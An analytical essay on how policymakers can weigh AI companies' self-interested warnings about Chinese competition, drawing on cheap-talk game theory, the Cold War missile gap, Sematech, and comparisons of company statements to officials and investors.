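All this applies to claims that rest on a company's word, not to evidence that others can check. When OpenAI told the White House how much generating capacity China had added, officials could compare the figure with published statistics instead of trusting OpenAI.

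### How much a biased speaker can convey

To use Bayes' rule, the official has to guess how often the company would warn her. The economists Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what a biased speaker will choose to tell a listener who knows about the bias. They studied what economists now call cheap talk, meaning statements that cost the speaker nothing and that the listener can't check. The standard example has three steps:

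1. A company learns how serious a threat is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The official knows only that every value is equally likely.
2. The company sends her a message.
3. She chooses a response on the same scale. She wants it to match the threat, while the company wants it to be higher by a fixed amount, b.

In the notation of MIT OpenCourseWare (2024), θ is the threat and a is the response. The official wants a response of θ, while the company wants θ + b. The official's payoff is −(θ − a)² and the company's is −(θ + b − a)², so each loses more the further a is from the response they want.

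The official can't rely on exact reports in this situation. If she believed them, a company that saw a threat of 0.40 and had a bias of 0.05 would report 0.45. She would learn to subtract 0.05, the company would learn to add more, and soon the numbers would be meaningless. Rough categories can remain informative, because the company can exaggerate only by moving up a whole category, which may bring a bigger response than it wants.

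When the official hears a category, her best response is its midpoint. A company whose threat lies exactly on the border between two categories must be equally happy with either response, or it would start to exaggerate. Its ideal response is b above the border, so the two midpoints must be equally far from that point. This happens only if each category is 4b wider than the one below it. If there are N categories and the lowest has width w, the widths add up to

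Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since w must be greater than zero, 2N(N − 1)b must be less than 1. The largest N that satisfies this condition is the largest number of distinct messages the official can believe.

With b = 0.05, three messages give 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6, which is less than 1, but four give 1.2. So the company can credibly report at most three levels of threat.

| Message | True threat | Official's response |
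|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Moderate | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Severe | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

The strongest warning is the least precise, because it covers more than half the scale. The messages still reduce the listener's typical error (the root mean square) from 0.29 with no information to 0.13.

With b = 0.25, two messages give exactly 1, but the value must be less than 1, so only one message is possible. The company says the same thing whatever it knows, and the official does best to ignore it and choose a response of 0.5. *Cheap talk and strategic communication* (Heller, 2026) also describes how information disappears as the bias grows.

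According to the MIT notes, a speaker whose interests are directly opposed to the listener's can convey nothing. The notes also cover a speaker who prefers the same responses whatever the truth is. A company that would like a subsidy whether or not China is a threat is close to that position. The official can believe different messages from such a speaker only if the speaker doesn't mind which one he sends, because if one message brought more money, he would always send that one.

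The theorem in Columbia University's lecture notes allows any number of categories up to the maximum, including just one. An official can therefore reasonably ignore every company, because companies that expect to be ignored have no reason to choose their words carefully. But she gives up useful information if their bias is small.

Washington differs from this model because companies come back every year and have reputations to protect, and officials can consult several of them. The economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in *A Model of Expertise* (2001) that a decision-maker gains nothing by adding a second expert with the same bias as the first, but always gains by consulting two with opposite biases. By this reasoning, an official can learn more about chip exports from both Nvidia and Anthropic than from ten developers that all want data-centre subsidies.

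### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. A month later the Gaither committee, a panel of outside experts, warned President Eisenhower that the Soviet Union might soon be able to destroy America's bombers on the ground. It recommended about $44 billion of extra spending over several years, more than a year's defence budget. In 1958 American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1961.

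Some of the people who gave the highest figures stood to gain from them. The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles, expected many more Soviet ones than the Army and Navy did. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary who wanted to be president, got some of his figures from Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which built America's first intercontinental missile, the Atlas. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated too, boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

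There was no gap in the Soviet Union's favour. In September 1961, after studying photographs from the new Corona spy satellites, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union probably had four, and the United States already had dozens of missiles.

The false alarm still raised spending. Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed, but he asked Congress for about $1.3 billion of extra defence money in January 1958. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 campaign. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, but Kennedy added $6 billion to the defence budget in his first seven months as president, much of it because of the crisis over Berlin. The United States later built 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

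The early estimates described how many missiles Soviet factories could make at full effort. Soviet leaders chose instead to build very few of their clumsy first model and wait for a better one. A country's capacity to do something is poor evidence that it has done it, so people who infer from China's power stations or five-year plans that it will soon have the best AI risk making the same mistake.

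Officials settled the question of Soviet missiles by photographing them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes AI as a technology that "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". That is true of a model's abilities, but researchers can use satellites to photograph the data centres where companies train models, as they did at Huawei's site in Horinger.

### Japanese chips and Sematech

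American chipmakers were largely right when they warned about Japan. In the 1970s they dominated the world market for memory chips. By 1986 Japanese companies had about three quarters of it and had passed the Americans in total chip sales. The American chipmakers' lobby group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, told Washington that Japan was protecting its home market while its companies sold chips abroad below cost, and that American weapons would soon depend on foreign parts.

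The companies that gave this warning benefited from it. The Reagan administration signed an agreement with Japan in 1986 to stop the dumping of cheap chips and open the Japanese market, and it imposed tariffs on Japanese electronics the next year. In 1987, fourteen American companies formed Sematech, a research consortium to improve chip manufacturing. The Defense Department gave it about $100 million a year, and the members matched that amount.

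Motive alone could not distinguish the warning about missiles from the warning about chips, since the Air Force and the chipmakers both stood to gain. But the chipmakers could point to sales they had already lost, whereas the Air Force was forecasting missiles that nobody had seen. Intel, which had started out as a memory company, even stopped making standard memory chips in 1985, and few companies would give up their original business just to persuade Congress.

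The policy is harder to defend than the warning. In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared Sematech's members with other American chipmakers. They estimated that membership reduced a company's own spending on research and development by about 9 per cent, or roughly $300 million across the members. The members may have stopped duplicating one another's work and got more from each dollar. But in that case they had good reason to pay for the consortium themselves, and the public money may have produced little extra research. Sematech gave up federal funding after 1996 and continued to operate.

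Sematech also spent heavily on GCA, an American maker of the machines that print circuits on chips, but GCA closed in 1993. T. J. Rodgers, who ran the chipmaker Cypress, complained that the government was subsidising his larger competitors. Amazon or Google could make a similar complaint about credit for AI "newcomers", though that subsidy would help a smaller rival.

American companies regained the lead in world chip sales in about 1993. Sematech's supporters gave it much of the credit, but Intel's success with microprocessors, South Korean competition in memory chips and Japan's economic slump had also helped. The chipmakers had correctly described what was happening to them, but their most frightening forecast, that losing memory chips would bring down the rest of the American industry, was wrong.

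### Why interest groups exaggerate threats

The political scientist Jack Snyder offered a general explanation for such exaggeration in *Myths of Empire* (1991). He studied why Germany, Japan and other great powers had expanded abroad until they provoked coalitions that defeated or exhausted them. He found that the gains from expansion or an arms build-up go to a few groups, such as armed services and heavy industry, while the whole country shares the cost. A $10 billion subsidy gives the company that receives it a strong reason to lobby, but it costs each American only about $30, so hardly any taxpayer has a reason to object.

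These groups seldom win by arguing for their own profits, so they argue that the country is in danger. They are often persuasive because they know more about the danger than anyone else. They also trade favours, as when a navy that wants ships and landowners who want tariffs support each other, and the country ends up with more commitments than any single group asked for. Snyder added that leaders who repeat such arguments for years may come to believe them, or may find that the public believes them too firmly for the leaders to back down.

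*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites Snyder in comparing the technology industry's lobbying with past cases in which well-informed groups exaggerated foreign threats. The paper says that some people in the industry probably believe what they say about China, while others may be inflating the threat. Snyder describes how people can come to believe arguments they first made because they were useful, which suggests that the same person could do both at different times.

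Snyder's theory fits some of the AI lobbying well. OpenAI's submission of March 2025 tied its requests on copyright, state laws, power lines and government contracts to one warning about China, giving many different interests a reason to support it. But the theory works best when interested groups can agree on a common programme, and on chip exports Nvidia and Anthropic are trying to defeat each other's policies. Snyder also thought that democracies correct such myths more easily, because the voters who bear the burdens can object. American voters did so in November 2026 when they rejected data centres, whose burdens are easy to see for the people living beside them.

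Snyder's theory explains why people exaggerate a threat, but it doesn't establish whether the threat exists. It would have predicted the chipmakers' lobbying against Japan whether or not Japanese companies were winning.

### Checking a warning

The two older warnings and the theory suggest five questions to ask about a new one.

1. Has someone with nothing to gain measured the threat?
2. Does the speaker tell officials, investors and customers the same thing?
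3. Has the speaker paid a price that someone who didn't believe the warning would have refused to pay?
4. Would the policy the speaker asks for reduce the threat?
5. Does the speaker change position when the evidence changes?

Independent measurement matters most because it tests the claim directly. But the people who do the measuring can have interests too. The Air Force had its own intelligence staff, and CAISI belongs to the department that enforces the chip controls. Measurements are more convincing when two testers with different interests get similar results, as CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute roughly did for hacking.

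Whether a threat is real and whether a proposed policy would reduce it are separate questions. The chipmakers' warnings about Japan were largely correct, but the best study of Sematech leaves open whether its subsidy led to any additional research. It also helps to ask whether the company would want the same policy if China had no AI industry. OpenAI would still want to train on copyrighted books, and Meta would still prefer lighter privacy laws, but Anthropic would have less reason to care where Nvidia sold its chips.

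A warning is more informative if the person giving it is willing to revise it, because a listener learns nothing from advice that would be the same whatever happened. Amodei and Huang could both fit almost any news from China into their arguments about chips. A forecast with a date is more useful because people can see whether it was wrong. Anthropic took some risk of being proved wrong in May 2026, when it attached the year 2028 to the lead it hoped America could secure. It added that the opportunity "will not necessarily remain open for long". The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, emphasized this urgency. A tight deadline may be real, but it also leaves officials less time to check the warning, as the Gaither committee's deadline did.

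### Signals that cost something

Actions can be more convincing than words if they cost enough. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik 2005) builds on earlier work showing that speakers can convey more than they could by talk alone if they can publicly destroy some of their own money. Companies do this when they turn away customers or give up contracts.

A sacrifice is good evidence that a company believes its own warning only if it is larger than what the company could expect to gain from being believed. Suppose a policy is worth $1 billion to a company, and a sacrifice that impresses officials raises the chance of getting it from 30 to 50 per cent. The extra 20 percentage points are worth $200 million. A cynical company would give up $100 million for that, so a sacrifice of that size is weak evidence. A $500 million sacrifice would be stronger evidence, because a cynical company would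 expect to lose money by making it.

Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers may not pass this test, because the company might gain more from the ban than it lost. The lost profit was smaller than the lost revenue, and nobody outside the company knows how much it expects to gain from weaker Chinese competition. Palantir told investors in its 2020 prospectus that it did not seek business with the Chinese Communist Party. It probably gave up little, since Beijing was unlikely to buy software from a company backed by the CIA's venture fund.

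Even if a speaker risks a great deal to back a warning, that shows only that the speaker believes it. Leopold Aschenbrenner has invested money based on his beliefs about AI, but his fund could lose it all, and it could also make a large profit even if China never races the United States.

### What companies tell investors

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range along which company statements fall. Speakers at one end can lie freely, which is called cheap talk. Speakers at the other end can hide facts but not invent them, because listeners can verify what they hear. Most real communication is somewhere in between, because lying has some downside for the speaker.

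Securities filings, the reports that American companies must give investors and regulators, are easier to verify than speeches or interviews. Investors can sue over a false statement, and regulators can punish it. Lying to Congress is also a crime, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a forecast about China was a lie. Filings are therefore a good test of consistency, but only for companies that have to make them. OpenAI and Scale AI have not sold shares to the public, so this test has not applied to them.

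Lawyers list almost everything that could go wrong in a company's filings, because shareholders can sue over a danger the company left out but rarely over one it mentioned. A filing that lists China as a risk is therefore weak evidence that the company believes the threat is serious. Financial forecasts and large commitments are better evidence, because a company loses money or credibility when they are wrong.

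Nvidia has told investors much the same about Chinese competition as it has told officials. It named Huawei as a leading competitor in its annual report of February 2024. A year later it told investors that export controls had harmed its competitive position, which is the commercial part of the argument Jensen Huang still makes in Washington. His resignation in November 2026 lasted only 11 days, according to Betz (2026) in *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy*, and he now faces questions from Congress about export controls.

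The other half of Huang's argument is that the United States will lose the race if Nvidia loses China. Nvidia's financial results neither support nor refute this. In November 2026 Nvidia reported that data-centre revenue had risen 110 per cent in a year. It also raised its commitments to buy supplies from $279 billion to $390 billion while assuming no revenue from AI chips in China for the next quarter, as secwatch.observer reported. Nvidia is betting that it can grow a great deal without Chinese customers for now. Huang could reply that the danger from Huawei is years away. Still, the threat is described to investors as one to Nvidia's sales and to officials as one to the country.

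Anthropic filed its first prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), on 26 October. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarises what the company told investors about China, which is worth comparing with its advice to officials.

| Subject | To officials | To investors |
|---|---|---|
| AI regulation | Pass binding safety rules and limit the pace of progress | Stricter Western rules could let competitors elsewhere innovate and grow faster |
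| Chip controls | Tighten them | They have already affected the supply of chips, and changes could affect the price of computing power |
| Copying of Claude | It helps Chinese companies stay close behind | It could let competitors sell similar products more cheaply |
| Chinese-linked customers | Anthropic has barred many of them itself | Government restrictions could shrink its market |

These statements don't contradict one another. A company can support a rule and admit that the rule may cost it money, and the admission makes its support more credible. But the statements differ in emphasis. Chhabra described a danger to the country when he told the Senate in December 2025 that China "meaningfully lags only on compute". Investors read mainly about lost sales and legal trouble, and Meta could have given them the same warning about regulation.

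Anthropic also admitted to investors that its efforts to comply with export rules had not always worked and that it had reported violations to the government. It did not want to publicize this while asking Washington to enforce the rules more strictly, so the admission is more believable than most of what it says about China.

The gap is wider on the dangers of AI. Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Mowshowitz, a commentator who takes those risks very seriously, thinks the company mentioned them only briefly and played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). By his reading, Anthropic told investors that it must use AI to speed up its own AI research or lose to its rivals, and that it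 would not slow down alone.

This is consistent with Amodei's call in September for the whole industry to slow down, since a company can want limits on everyone and still move fast until they exist. Even so, officials heard more about the need for limits, while investors heard more about the need for speed. A month after filing, Anthropic delayed a training run without waiting for its competitors, so in this case it did more for safety than Mowshowitz had expected from the prospectus.

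### The six cases compared

The table applies the five questions to the six cases. Nvidia and Anthropic have separate rows for their argument about chips because the answers for the two companies are so different.

| Case | Independent measurement | Same message to all? | Costly signal | Would the policy reduce the threat? | Willing to revise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2017 | An official found no Chinese AGI project | No, the rival was China or Google | None | Only if the project existed | No, the claim came up repeatedly without proof |
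| Scale AI and Palantir | Contradicts Wang on military spending; can't test Karp's claim | Mostly | Small, from Palantir | Partly | Little sign of it |
| OpenAI, 2025–26 | Supports the electricity figures, not imminent overtaking | Mixed on guarantees | None | Power lines yes, tax credit for data centres doubtful | Changed its requests more than its warning |
| Nvidia on chips | Huawei is growing but far behind | Yes on Huawei, no on who leads | None | Only if China stays dependent | Changed its estimate, not its advice |
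| Anthropic on chips | Supports a US lead, especially in chips | Mostly, with a different emphasis | Lost sales and government work | Probably, until about 2030 | Changed its estimate, not its advice |
| Meta and Andreessen Horowitz | Safety rules would cost days of the lead | Varied by audience | None | Hardly | Little sign of it |
| OpenAI and Anthropic on Kimi K3 | K3 was months behind; outsiders can't check the copying | In public yes, in private disputed | Some, since both opposed a ban | It would slow copying | OpenAI moved to compulsory testing |

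In all six cases, at least one company asked for something it had a commercial reason to want. Independent measurements never showed China ahead in AI overall, but they often showed Chinese companies only months behind. Huang and Amodei both changed their estimates of China more readily than their advice. This is more suspicious in Huang's case because his estimate swung within days.

The cases differ most in what an official could have checked at the time. Any congressional aide could have looked up Wang's sources or OpenAI's electricity figures, but only an intelligence agency could have looked for the secret Chinese programme Altman warned of. Meta did not estimate in its advertisements how many months of its lead the United States would lose to a regulation, so others had to calculate that themselves.

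The dispute over chips is the hardest to settle by these methods. Researchers can count the chips Huawei makes, but not the chips it would have made if Nvidia had kept its Chinese customers. Anthropic has given up more for its position than Nvidia has, which is evidence that it believes what it says. That evidence should carry little weight in choosing a policy, because a sincere company can misjudge how Beijing will respond as easily as a cynical one.

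Consistency alone does little to make a warning useful. Karp has told everyone much the same thing about China for years, but officials can learn very little from his claim because it can't be tested. OpenAI has been less consistent about what it wanted from the government, but its electricity figures would be more useful than Karp's convictions to an official deciding what to build.
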